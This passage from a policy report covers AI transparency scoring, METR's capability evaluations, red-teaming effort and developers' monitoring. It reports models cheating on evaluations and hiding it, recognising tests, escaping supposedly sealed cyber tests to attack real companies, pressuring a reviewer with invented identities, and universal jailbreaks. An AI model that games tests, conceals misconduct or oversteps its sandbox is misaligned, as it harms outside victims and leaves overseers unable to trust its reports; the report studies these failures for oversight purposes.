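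The lab's list of specific omissions is more persuasive than the grades. Most developers said that they used Common Crawl, a regularly updated archive of web pages, but not which version, so a publisher can't look up whether its pages were in it. No developer named the specific websites it had crawled, although the template asks for them. Some, including Mistral, left out the names of their crawlers, which a website owner needs in order to block them. Other answers were too vague to use, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may use" a certain method to filter illegal content. An earlier Microsoft document, for its Phi-4 model, answered a question about data sources with the sentence "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". (Microsoft hadn't labelled that document as its official summary.)

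Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index is broader in scope, scoring each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators. In the latest edition, from 2025, 34 indicators concern what goes into a model (data, labour and computing power), 30 concern the model itself and its testing, and 36 concern its distribution, use and effects. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), was meant to encourage disclosure as well as measure it. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), the researchers began asking companies to submit their own reports.

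| Edition | Companies scored | Source of the information | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Researchers collected what was public | 37 |
| 2024 | 14 | Companies submitted reports | 58 |
| 2025 | 13 | Seven companies submitted reports; researchers gathered the rest | 41 |

The lower scores in 2025 are not directly comparable with earlier ones. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) used revised indicators, several of them harder to satisfy, and added four companies, two of which tied for the lowest score. But companies did disclose less in some respects. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score dropped from 60 to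 31, which seems too large a fall to be explained by the new indicators alone.

Companies disclosed the least about their models' training data, training compute, usage and economic effects. Google, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. The large US developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain nothing from a very good one.

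Signing the EU Code seems to make little difference to how much developers publish about their models. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored the documentation of 39 models on 21 questions. *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (2026) explains that the questions came from the Code's transparency chapter and documentation form. Models from signatories averaged 27.6 points and the others 26.3. Signatories did better on use and deployment but worse on training data (45.1% against 51.2%) and on compute and energy (5.6% against 16.7%). More of the non-signatories' models are open-weight, which probably explains part of the gap, since publishing a model's weights requires documenting its architecture. Even so, signatories had promised to document these subjects, at least for regulators, and made little of that documentation public.

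### Why documents spread faster than detail

Writing a document takes little effort compared with a month of outside evaluation, and small open-source teams have produced some of the best training-data summaries. A missing document is also easy to notice. Fortune was questioning Google about the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro within days of the launch, whereas a weak test can go unnoticed for years. Developers can also reuse much of the text, because California, New York and the FRONTIER Act all call for a report with each new model. These are good reasons to expect more documentation, but they don't give developers a reason to improve it.

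The average quality of documentation can fall as more companies publish it, simply because the companies that join later publish worse documentation. The four developers that had published summaries by January 2026 did so before anyone could fine them, and all earned at least a B+ for transparency. The companies that started publishing around the enforcement date had more to hide and were less willing to publish, and they brought the average down to a C.

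They also had more to lose from disclosure. Anthropic settled one copyright case over training data for $1.5 billion, and Reddit has sued it for allegedly scraping users' comments. A list of crawled websites would give other plaintiffs a place to start. Publicly, the companies cite technical complexity and say they can't trace every source precisely, according to Génération-NT's *Les géants de l'IA défient l'Europe en cachant leurs données d'entraînement*. Penalties for false statements, like those in SB 53, may add to the vagueness, because "may use" is easier to defend than a definite claim.

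Developers also cite trade secrets as a reason to disclose less. California's AB 2013, a separate law in force since January 2026, requires a "high-level summary" of training data under 12 headings but doesn't define how much detail is enough. Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* describes the choice and processing of data as a "secret recipe" that competitors could copy from a detailed disclosure. For system cards, there is also a security argument against publishing biology tests in full, and the Seoul commitments let companies withhold information that would increase risk.

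The security argument is sound, but it applies to a fairly small part of a system card and hardly at all to the name of a web crawler. On trade secrets, Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026) argue in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* that AB 2013 demands no source code, model weights or proprietary secrets, only something like the ingredient label on food. They also point out that the public knows about child sexual abuse material in one widely used image dataset only because outside researchers could inspect it. The EU template already makes concessions to the companies. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticizes the Commission for settling for broad ranges when campaigners had wanted exact dataset sizes. It is hard to justify leaving out information the template does ask for when it already allows developers to be so imprecise.

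Filling those gaps would help copyright holders most. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that a list of a dataset's contents still leaves out the practices, standards and reasoning that shaped it. A system card that reports a score without the method is similarly incomplete.

American courts may narrow what states can require developers to disclose. xAI has sued California over its training-data law, AB 2013, claiming that it violates the company's free-speech rights and threatens its intellectual property. A trial court refused to block enforcement, and xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit. A win on free speech would directly affect only AB 2013, but developers could try the same argument against the safety reports that SB 53 requires.

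## Can capability evaluations keep pace with the models?

The scores in a system card come from capability evaluations, and the strongest models are becoming too capable for those evaluations to measure. By mid-2026, METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of how much work a model can do alone, had stopped giving reliable figures for the newest models. METR responded in November with much longer tasks. Evaluators can probably keep up for a while by lengthening the tasks, but each round costs more and takes longer than the last.

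### How an evaluation works

An evaluator starts by choosing a threat. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it considered two threats, that the model might automate AI research and that it might copy itself and keep running outside anyone's control. Nobody can safely stage either threat, so the evaluator measures an ability that the threat would require. METR measured how long a software task the model could complete without help. A model that fails at short tasks is very unlikely to run a research programme. Success on longer tasks is harder to interpret, since the threat may also require skills that the tasks don't test.

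The next job is building the tasks, and good ones are hard to write. METR's suite from January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can check the answer. In preparing this version, METR (2026) removed 15 of the 170 tasks in the old suite and revised another 53. People had already been citing that suite for most of a year, yet two in five of its tasks needed to be changed or removed, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors, or a model could easily get the marks without doing the work.

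METR then measures how hard each task is for a person by how long it takes. For most tasks, it pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to finish as quickly as they can, using the same instructions and tools as the model. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. These people are new to the work and so slower than someone who already knows the project, which is why METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a two-hour task to two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer.

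The next step is elicitation, in which the evaluator puts the model in a scaffold, software that gives it tools and feeds the results back to it. METR tries out scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks and fixes failures unrelated to ability. It then runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set. The choice of scaffold can change the result. When METR changed its evaluation software but kept the same tasks, its estimate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, while its estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. Both shifts were within the margin of error, but a task-by-task comparison confirmed that o3 had done significantly better with the old software. An evaluator with only the new software would have slightly underestimated o3 and had no way to notice.

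Finally, a program scores each run, and METR looks for cheating, first with software and then with human reviewers. It fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the time a person needs for a task, the model's chance of success is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(b ln t − a)),

where *a* and *b* are the values that best fit that model's successes and failures. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which p(t) is one half, which works out as e^(a/b). For 80% reliability the same curve gives e^((a − ln 4)/b), which is shorter. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

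People often misread a model's time horizon. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, so the odds on a particular task can be very different. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest. The whole measurement procedure takes at least one to two weeks, which is longer than some outside testers get before a release.

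The evaluator must then compare the result, a number of hours, with a threshold in the developer's framework, such as the ability to automate AI research fully. No formula does this, so the evaluator has to use judgement. That is easy when a model is far below the threshold and gets much harder as the model approaches it.

### Where the measurement breaks down

To measure a model's ability, a test suite needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated the model's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy." The suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed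 people on just 5 of them, while the other 26 have estimated times. Since May 2026, METR has warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

When so few tasks decide the result, small choices in the analysis matter more. Correcting a statistical mistake in March cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones (METR, 2026). The estimated times that people need for the tasks are another weak point. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that a consistent error in those times, as large as the usual spread between people, would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 12-hour horizon could then be 5 hours or 28. Counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%.

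The doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every variation. So METR's chart is fairly good evidence of how fast models are improving, but weaker evidence of how capable any one model is. Safety frameworks need the latter, because their thresholds are set at levels of capability. The trend is also measured on an uneven scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used METR's 228 tasks to work out how human time converts into difficulty for a model, and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

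Cheating did more damage than any of this. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had evaluated on the same scaffold (METR, 2026). In one case, the model hid code in its interim submissions that exposed the task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating runs.

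| How the cheating runs count | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Far outside the suite's reliable range |

None of the three is clearly right. Counting the runs as failures assumes that the model couldn't have done the work without cheating, which nobody knows. It also puts Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* pointed out. Counting them as successes treats finding the answer key as the same as solving the problem, although if the threat is hacking, breaking into the test arguably demonstrates the relevant skill. Leaving them out removes the data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

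METR didn't consider any of the numbers robust. It still concluded that Sol was not at OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. That conclusion was probably sound, but it depended little on independent testing, because OpenAI had supplied those benchmark scores.

Models' ability to recognise tests is also a growing problem, because it can make a good result misleading. In November 2026, METR's *Notes* described recent models as increasingly able to tell tests of behaviour from tests of capability, often because the environment looks fake.

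Even an accurate time horizon can be a poor guide to real work, where goals shift and people disagree about whether a job is finished. METR found that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written fixes that pass the automatic checks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That implies a 50% horizon of perhaps three hours or less, eight months after METR measured 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work, with rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

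In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such data that forecasts built on METR's chart greatly exaggerate what models can do, and that the gap is widening. His argument is persuasive for research, where much of the difficulty is deciding what to try. It is weaker for cyber attacks, because an attacker knows at once whether a break-in worked and can try again as often as needed, which is close to how a benchmark works. OpenAI's figures aren't very comforting either, since the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks, though only 23% in March, doubled in seven months.

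Evaluators are cautious about generalizing from test results. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to learn much from a test beyond its specific setting. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, added that results vary more when testers evaluate a system of several agents rather than a single model, which is increasingly how developers use models.

### What longer tasks cost

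METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes those capabilities as also "getting harder to measure". It adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. Adding such tasks is the obvious remedy when models outgrow a suite, but it is expensive to repeat.

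Suppose a hypothetical evaluator wants twenty tasks of 80 hours each and pays three experts $100 an hour each to do every task. Timing the experts costs 20 × 80 × 3 × $100, or $480,000. If the length of task models can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. Equally challenging tasks for the new models would then take 640 hours each, and timing the experts would cost $3.84 million. The year after that, it would cost about $31 million.

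These figures leave out the cost of writing the tasks, running the models and paying for failed attempts. Four months is also a fairly cautious assumption. METR's January data gave a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. At the 89-day rate, the bill after one year would be about $8 million.

A large developer could afford this. At list prices, an OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth of coding agents a day in October 2026, so ten such researchers would use $3.84 million worth in 17 days. METR would find that sum much harder to afford. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes it as a 30-person nonprofit funded mainly by private philanthropy.

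A shortage of time is harder to fix. A 640-hour task takes one person 16 weeks full-time, and the evaluator can't speed it up by splitting it among several people, because a task that divides neatly isn't really a long task. By the time the experts finished, the models' horizon would have almost doubled again. Somewhere between 80 and 640 hours, timing people on every task becomes impractical for anyone who needs an answer before a release.

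### Cheaper ways to find out

One way to keep pace would be to have AI systems build the tests, but so far they aren't good at it. METR's update included an exercise in which models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Automation helps more with checking test runs. METR already uses language models to flag suspicious runs for human review, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes improvements to the automated monitors for cheating and deliberate underperformance.

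Models may well learn to write useful evaluations. If costs double every four months, saving a fixed proportion helps only temporarily, and a method that cuts costs to an eighth offsets just one year of growth. A method that improves along with the models could help for longer. But evaluators would then rely on systems much like the ones they are testing, at the point where they are least able to check the work themselves.

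Evaluators can already use proxies. The simplest is an estimate of how long a person would need for a task. METR uses such estimates for most of its longest tasks, though they introduce the errors described above. Another is to study real use. METR has tried to put an upper limit on productivity gains by analysing 5,305 transcripts of its own technical staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It has also tracked the contributions of people and agents to a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Evaluators don't have to invent tasks for such studies, which also capture the messiness of real work.

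*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is METR's most ambitious attempt to learn from real use. The assessors examined Anthropic's internal benchmark scores, computing use, staff surveys and code output, and conducted about 15 interviews, rather than setting the model tasks. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate, although 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. This addresses the threat of automated AI research much more directly than a time horizon does. But much of the evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the assessment on trust.

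The final step, comparing the result with a threshold, was no easier. In a comment quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. She based this on her reading of the policy's wording alongside the report. Usage data also has two limits that more access can't remove. It exists only once people have been using the model, which is too late to decide whether to let staff use it. It also can't show whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, because a developer's own staff have no reason to ask for that.

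Sharing tests would spread the cost. In the illustration, eight developers who split the $3.84 million suite would each pay $480,000 again, though a year later each share would be $3.84 million. A government institute could build and hold the suite, which would also make results easier to compare across companies. Some software is already shared this way. METR now runs its evaluations on Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, instead of its own system. Sharing the tasks is riskier because a model that has seen a task in training may reproduce a memorized answer. For its private tasks, METR uses only providers that agree to keep no data. Each additional company with a copy makes a leak more likely, so a shared suite would probably work best if one body ran it and the developers never saw its contents.

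The last alternative is to rely less on measuring capability. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be low-risk partly because it was a modest step beyond GPT-5, which METR had already assessed, with no risky changes to its design, its training incentives or what it could access. This argument is reasonable for a single small step. But it depends on the last full assessment, and it weakens as the steps add up, because a series of modest improvements can produce a model very different from the one that was tested.

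A developer could also assume that a model is dangerous and show that its safeguards would still hold. METR's report on Sol partly takes this approach. METR drew reassurance from OpenAI's monitoring of models inside the company and its decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, since such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. This seems the more promising approach for the most capable models, because evaluators don't need a 640-hour task to test for capabilities they already assume the model has. But it depends much more on monitoring and red-teaming, because evidence that safeguards work is weak unless people have tried hard to break them.

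### Why developers pay for tests anyway

Developers have good commercial reasons to measure what their models can do. They need to know whether months of training improved a model, and customers want to know which model to buy. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to outdo each other's time-horizon scores, and investors study METR's chart for signs that the AI boom is speeding up or slowing down. A long horizon helps sell a model, even though it is also a reason for caution. Developers would almost certainly keep funding this kind of test even if every safety law were repealed.

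Developers have less commercial interest in testing for dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving users or concealing mistakes, than in testing for skills they can sell. Customers mostly assume that a product doesn't do these things, so a clean result wins few sales. A bad result may mean an embarrassing disclosure, more work on safeguards or a later release. This affects how hard developers look. A developer that gets a disappointing score on a coding benchmark will try another scaffold and run the test again. If a test for deception finds nothing, the release can go ahead, and another month of searching would delay it. The same is true of tests for skills that a developer can't sell, such as helping with biological weapons.

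A clean result on behaviour is also less convincing than a high score on capability, because a model can behave well for the length of a test but can't complete dozens of long tasks by luck. METR found Sol's misconduct, which included cheating and hiding what it had done, oddly reassuring because the model was bad at concealing it. If a later model showed far less misconduct, METR would worry that it had learned to evade detection. METR doesn't think testing before release can settle the question, because settling it would take deep access to the developer's internal systems. A developer that pays for such a test may therefore get a good result and still not persuade the people it most needs to convince.

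Developers have some commercial interest in testing, because a coding agent that fakes its results is a bad product. Public failures also seem to change priorities. OpenAI recorded 77% more working weeks on safety and alignment research in September 2026 than in January, and growth picked up after July, when its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The figure covers all safety and alignment research, and OpenAI doesn't report how much went into testing.

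## How much does red-teaming find, and can it be repeated for every release?

Skilled attackers with enough time nearly always find a way past a model's safeguards. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it attacked, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A universal jailbreak is an attack that works across many kinds of forbidden request. Developers can repeat the less demanding forms of red-teaming for every release. The more thorough forms need skilled people, who are scarce, and cyber tests also need an environment that keeps the model away from real systems, which several testers failed to provide in 2026.

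### Four ways to attack a model

In expert red-teaming, a few specialists spend hours or weeks on one model. They need to know how models fail, and to know enough biology or hacking to recognise a dangerous answer. At a 2024 workshop covered by Freedom to Tinker, a Princeton technology-policy blog, OpenAI's Lama Ahmad distinguished a network of outside red-teamers, who look for new risks, from specialist groups that assess one subject.

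In automated red-teaming, a program, often another model, attacks the model being tested. This takes computing time and some engineering but little expert attention, so a developer can run it on every version. It also works well for rechecking old faults. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI tested it against jailbreaks from earlier rounds and then ran new automated attacks.

A public bug bounty pays outsiders for the failures they report. Anyone with an account can take part, usually by testing the same product customers use. OpenAI announced a bounty for universal jailbreaks alongside GPT-5.5 in April 2026, according to F41LUR3-F1R57's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026). Anthropic ran one on Fable 5, the safeguarded version of its Mythos 5 model, and SC Media, a cybersecurity news site, reported the results.

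Government testing gives expert attackers access that few others get, such as permission to switch off a developer's filters. It depends on the developer's consent. OpenAI, for example, describes its agreements with AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as voluntary. AISI reports that its 2025 work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological safeguards found dozens of vulnerabilities. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes AISI's later attack on that model's cyber safeguards. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) appears to cover the same exercise and gives the time it took.

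### Effort spent and failures found

| Target | Effort | Failures found | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology safeguards of one leading system | 10 minutes of expert time | A universal jailbreak, using a publicly known weakness | AISI |
| Biology safeguards of another, released six months later | Over 7 hours of expert time | A new universal jailbreak | AISI |
| GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards | About 6 hours | A universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious query OpenAI supplied | Digital Watch; The Star |
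| Fable 5, public bounty | About 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two for specific tasks | SC Media |
| Fable 5, automated attacks on cyber safeguards | Attacks of up to 400 turns | 5.4% succeeded, against 56.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 | SC Media |
| Astra, OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests | OpenAI's own set of requests | 8.5% not refused, against 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI |

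The increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours is a real improvement, but it isn't typical of the whole field, because biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended subjects. AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some very recent systems. It also found almost no relation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, so capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation). Resistance depended on how much work the developer had put into the model's defences. A developer therefore can't assume that a more capable model will resist attack better, and a red team's result for the last release is a fairly poor guide to the next if the safeguards have changed.

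The 1,000 hours of the Fable 5 bounty and AISI's six hours on GPT-5.5 don't establish that Fable 5 is harder to break, though it may well be. The bounty's 100,000 attempts averaged one every 36 seconds, so many were probably quick tries or scripts. Anthropic also conceded that the tasks in its automated test were mostly simple. Within weeks of the launch, it had added another classifier (a filter that screens requests and answers) before restoring access to the model, according to ThreatCluster, a news aggregator.

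### Why finding nothing proves little

A simplified calculation shows how much a clean result depends on effort. Suppose a team is equally likely to find a certain flaw in any given hour, and would need *m* hours on average. Its chance of finding the flaw within *h* hours is

P = 1 − e^(−h/m).

If *m* is 7 hours, a team that works for 21 hours has a 95% chance of finding the flaw, so a clean result is good evidence that no such flaw exists. If the safeguards improve fortyfold, as they did between AISI's two biology tests, *m* becomes 280 hours. The same 21 hours would then find the flaw only 7% of the time, and a clean result would be almost no evidence that it doesn't exist. To get back to 95%, the team would need 840 hours, or 21 working weeks for one person. As safeguards improve, red-teaming therefore takes longer to give the same confidence.

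The formula also assumes that the team has the skills to find the flaw. A biologist who doesn't know the latest attacks could work for a year and miss a flaw that a specialist would find in a day.

For two red-teaming results to be comparable, each report has to give the hours of skilled work as well as the number of attempts. It also needs to describe the testers' expertise, their access, and which safeguards were on, because a test measures the product when filters are on, but what the model can do or whether it refuses by itself when they are off. The report also needs to identify who chose the forbidden requests, since a developer that supplies them, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.5, also decides which subjects go untested.

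A report should also define what counts as a successful attack. AISI counts a universal jailbreak only if it gets forbidden answers about as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards, which is a demanding standard. OpenAI's 91.5% refusal rate for Astra includes only refusals by the model itself, so a filter could still block a request in the other 8.5%. The report should state whether the developer fixed the fault and whether the same team then tried again, because without a second attempt readers must rely on the developer's claim that the fix works.

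### When the tests reached real companies

In cyber tests, a model tries to break into a computer system, often with the model's own safeguards off, so the tests are safe only if the model can't reach real systems.

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test and attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which its models broke into real organisations. The tests ran in environments from Irregular, a contractor that tests models' hacking skills for several developers. The prompts told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open. In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, 15 real systems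 ran malicious software that a model had published. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had reached by the time of the report had noticed anything.

Anthropic told Irregular about the issue on 27 July, and Irregular alerted its other clients. On 4 August OpenAI reported that its models had also reached the public internet through an Irregular misconfiguration (Infosecurity Magazine, *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*). The next day Meta announced that one of its models had hacked another company (Pardesi and Dey, 2026, *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company*). Google was the last to disclose that its model, Gemini, had entered three companies' systems in May, partly by guessing passwords (TechRadar, *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*). Irregular attributed all these incidents to the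 same issue, yet the labs disclosed them up to seven weeks apart (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*).

Anthropic then found a fourth case, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. It reports that a wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. So for roughly six months, neither the contractor nor its clients had noticed that supposedly sealed tests could reach the internet. Relying on the same few contractors gives developers experienced testers, but it also lets one mistake affect most of the industry.

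The open connection doesn't fully explain the incidents. Anthropic at first called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models' written reasoning treated the targets as simulated. It later decided it had trusted that reasoning too much. When researchers reran the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the target was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. (Google says Gemini stopped in all three of its cases.) Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misconduct this severe. They had never included a cyber exercise that had no legitimate solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

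AISI had an incident of its own, in a test where it had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those 10 runs were with Mythos 5, about one in five of that model's 43 runs. In the most serious case, the model tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but admitted that several cases came close to causing it.

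### What the repairs did to cost and frequency

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. It had resumed them, including those by outside testers, by 31 August, when it published Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Outside groups that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards must now commit to a set of practices:

- They run tests in a sealed environment with no internet access by default, and verify the seal before every evaluation.
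- Before starting, they have the model itself try to escape, under close human supervision, and confirm that the exercise has a solution.
- The prompt states which targets and actions are allowed, as instructions rather than as claims about the environment.
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, alerts a person and ends the exercise if the model goes out of bounds.

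AISI made similar changes. Its staff must now justify internet access for each cyber test instead of granting it by default. AISI is also adding live monitoring and checks that tasks can be solved as intended. Irregular planned a white paper on containment.

Neither Anthropic nor AISI says how much this costs. Much of the work is done only once, because a team can reuse its sealed environment and live monitor. But for every evaluation, the team must check the seal, confirm that the tasks are solvable and supervise the escape attempt, which takes time from testers who may have only a couple of weeks before a release. University groups and small nonprofits can't spread the cost over several clients as a large contractor can, so some may stop testing models without safeguards.

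The frequency of testing seems to have recovered quickly. By early September, Irregular had tested Astra for OpenAI on three sets of hacking challenges, according to its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. In one set, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But the hazard remains. Anthropic's September system card for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model exploited a weakness in an outside tester's sandbox to read files beyond it, an incident Anthropic rated as low severity.

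### The legal position of outside researchers

Contractors and government institutes have permission to attack models, but independent researchers often don't. Developers' terms of service commonly forbid attempts to bypass safeguards, so researchers who try this to expose a flaw can lose their accounts and may worry about being sued.

Software security dealt with a similar problem through coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately to whoever can fix it, allows time for a repair and then publishes. Many companies also offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take action against people who follow the rules. Speakers at the 2024 workshop wanted both for AI. According to Freedom to Tinker, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council warned that existing protections cover security testing but not necessarily research on bias, toxicity or other harmful outputs.

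AI flaws are also harder to report. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said that when a fault lies in a model that many businesses build on, it isn't clear whom to tell. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face proposed a scheme for "coordinated flaw disclosure", with automated verification of reports and a process for settling disputes over what counts as a flaw. The dispute process matters because a developer may regard a biased answer as acceptable, whereas a crash is plainly a bug.

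Bug bounties already give their participants some of this protection. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs such programmes, told the workshop that they had reduced participants' legal risk. But a bounty covers only the faults a developer chooses to pay for, and a company looking for universal jailbreaks may have no interest in evidence of discrimination. A developer's safe harbour also couldn't protect a researcher whose test agent broke into someone else's system, because the developer can't waive the victim's claims.

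Researchers' access is also narrowing because Fable 5 blocks penetration testing, red-teaming and bug-bounty work on other systems. Anthropic expects to keep this restriction until it is better able to limit access to only the people it trusts. The restriction is reasonable given what the model can do, but it favours researchers who already have a relationship with the company.

### Which forms are likely to become routine

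Automated red-teaming is the kind most likely to accompany every release, because the developer owns the tools, needs nobody's permission and can rerun old attacks at little cost. But developers may train models to pass their own tests. The refusal rate could then approach 100% while a new kind of attack still works, so the score is much more informative when outsiders contribute new attacks.

Bounties will probably become permanent at the largest developers. They can stay open between releases, and the developer pays mainly for results. They work less well as a check before launch, when few outsiders can use the model.

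Expert red-teaming will probably be normal for flagship models, partly because the EU Code requires outside evaluators by default, but its depth will vary. A company that spends billions on computing can afford the testers' hours, but few people can find a new universal jailbreak, and they will need longer as safeguards improve. For minor updates, developers will be tempted to rely on the previous expert test and an automated rerun, which is defensible only if the safeguards haven't changed.

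Government testing is likely to remain selective. AISI studied a little over 30 systems in its first two years, about 15 a year across all developers, and companies can decline to take part. Cyber tests on the open internet will probably be the rarest, because each one now needs its own justification and someone watching it live.

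## Do developers detect and report what their systems do in use?

Developers monitor what customers do with their models, and since July 2026 OpenAI has been extending similar monitoring to the agents in its own research. Reporting is much less developed. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that month, no American state law clearly required the company to tell anyone. When another of its agents broke into an Australian government website, OpenAI notified the government four weeks after recording the incident internally.

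### Monitoring customers

Customers' requests and the model's answers pass through the developer's servers, so the developer can log them and run a classifier over them. If a request is clearly for malware, for example, the software blocks it within moments. Less certain cases go into a queue with the account's recent history, because forty questions about a toxin in a week are more concerning than one. A reviewer, often helped by a larger model, then clears, restricts or closes the account. In serious cases, the developer may also contact the police or the likely victim.

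When a customer runs an agent, the developer has to check actions as well as text. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has an "auto-review" mode in which a second model examines any action that needs elevated permissions before the agent takes it, and can block the action or ask the user. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face attack, staff ran this reviewer over records of the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run they tried. In another experiment, the instructions and software supplied to ChatGPT customers reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. These are a company's preliminary findings about its own products, but they suggest that its customers' agents had much better supervision than its researchers' agents.

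Privacy terms limit this kind of monitoring. Some business customers buy access on condition that the developer keeps none of their prompts, often for good reasons. METR, for example, insists on this for its private test tasks. A filter can still block a dangerous request as it arrives, but the developer can't connect this week's requests with last month's. An attacker who splits a job into harmless-looking requests is therefore hardest to catch on accounts with these terms.

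### Monitoring the company's own agents

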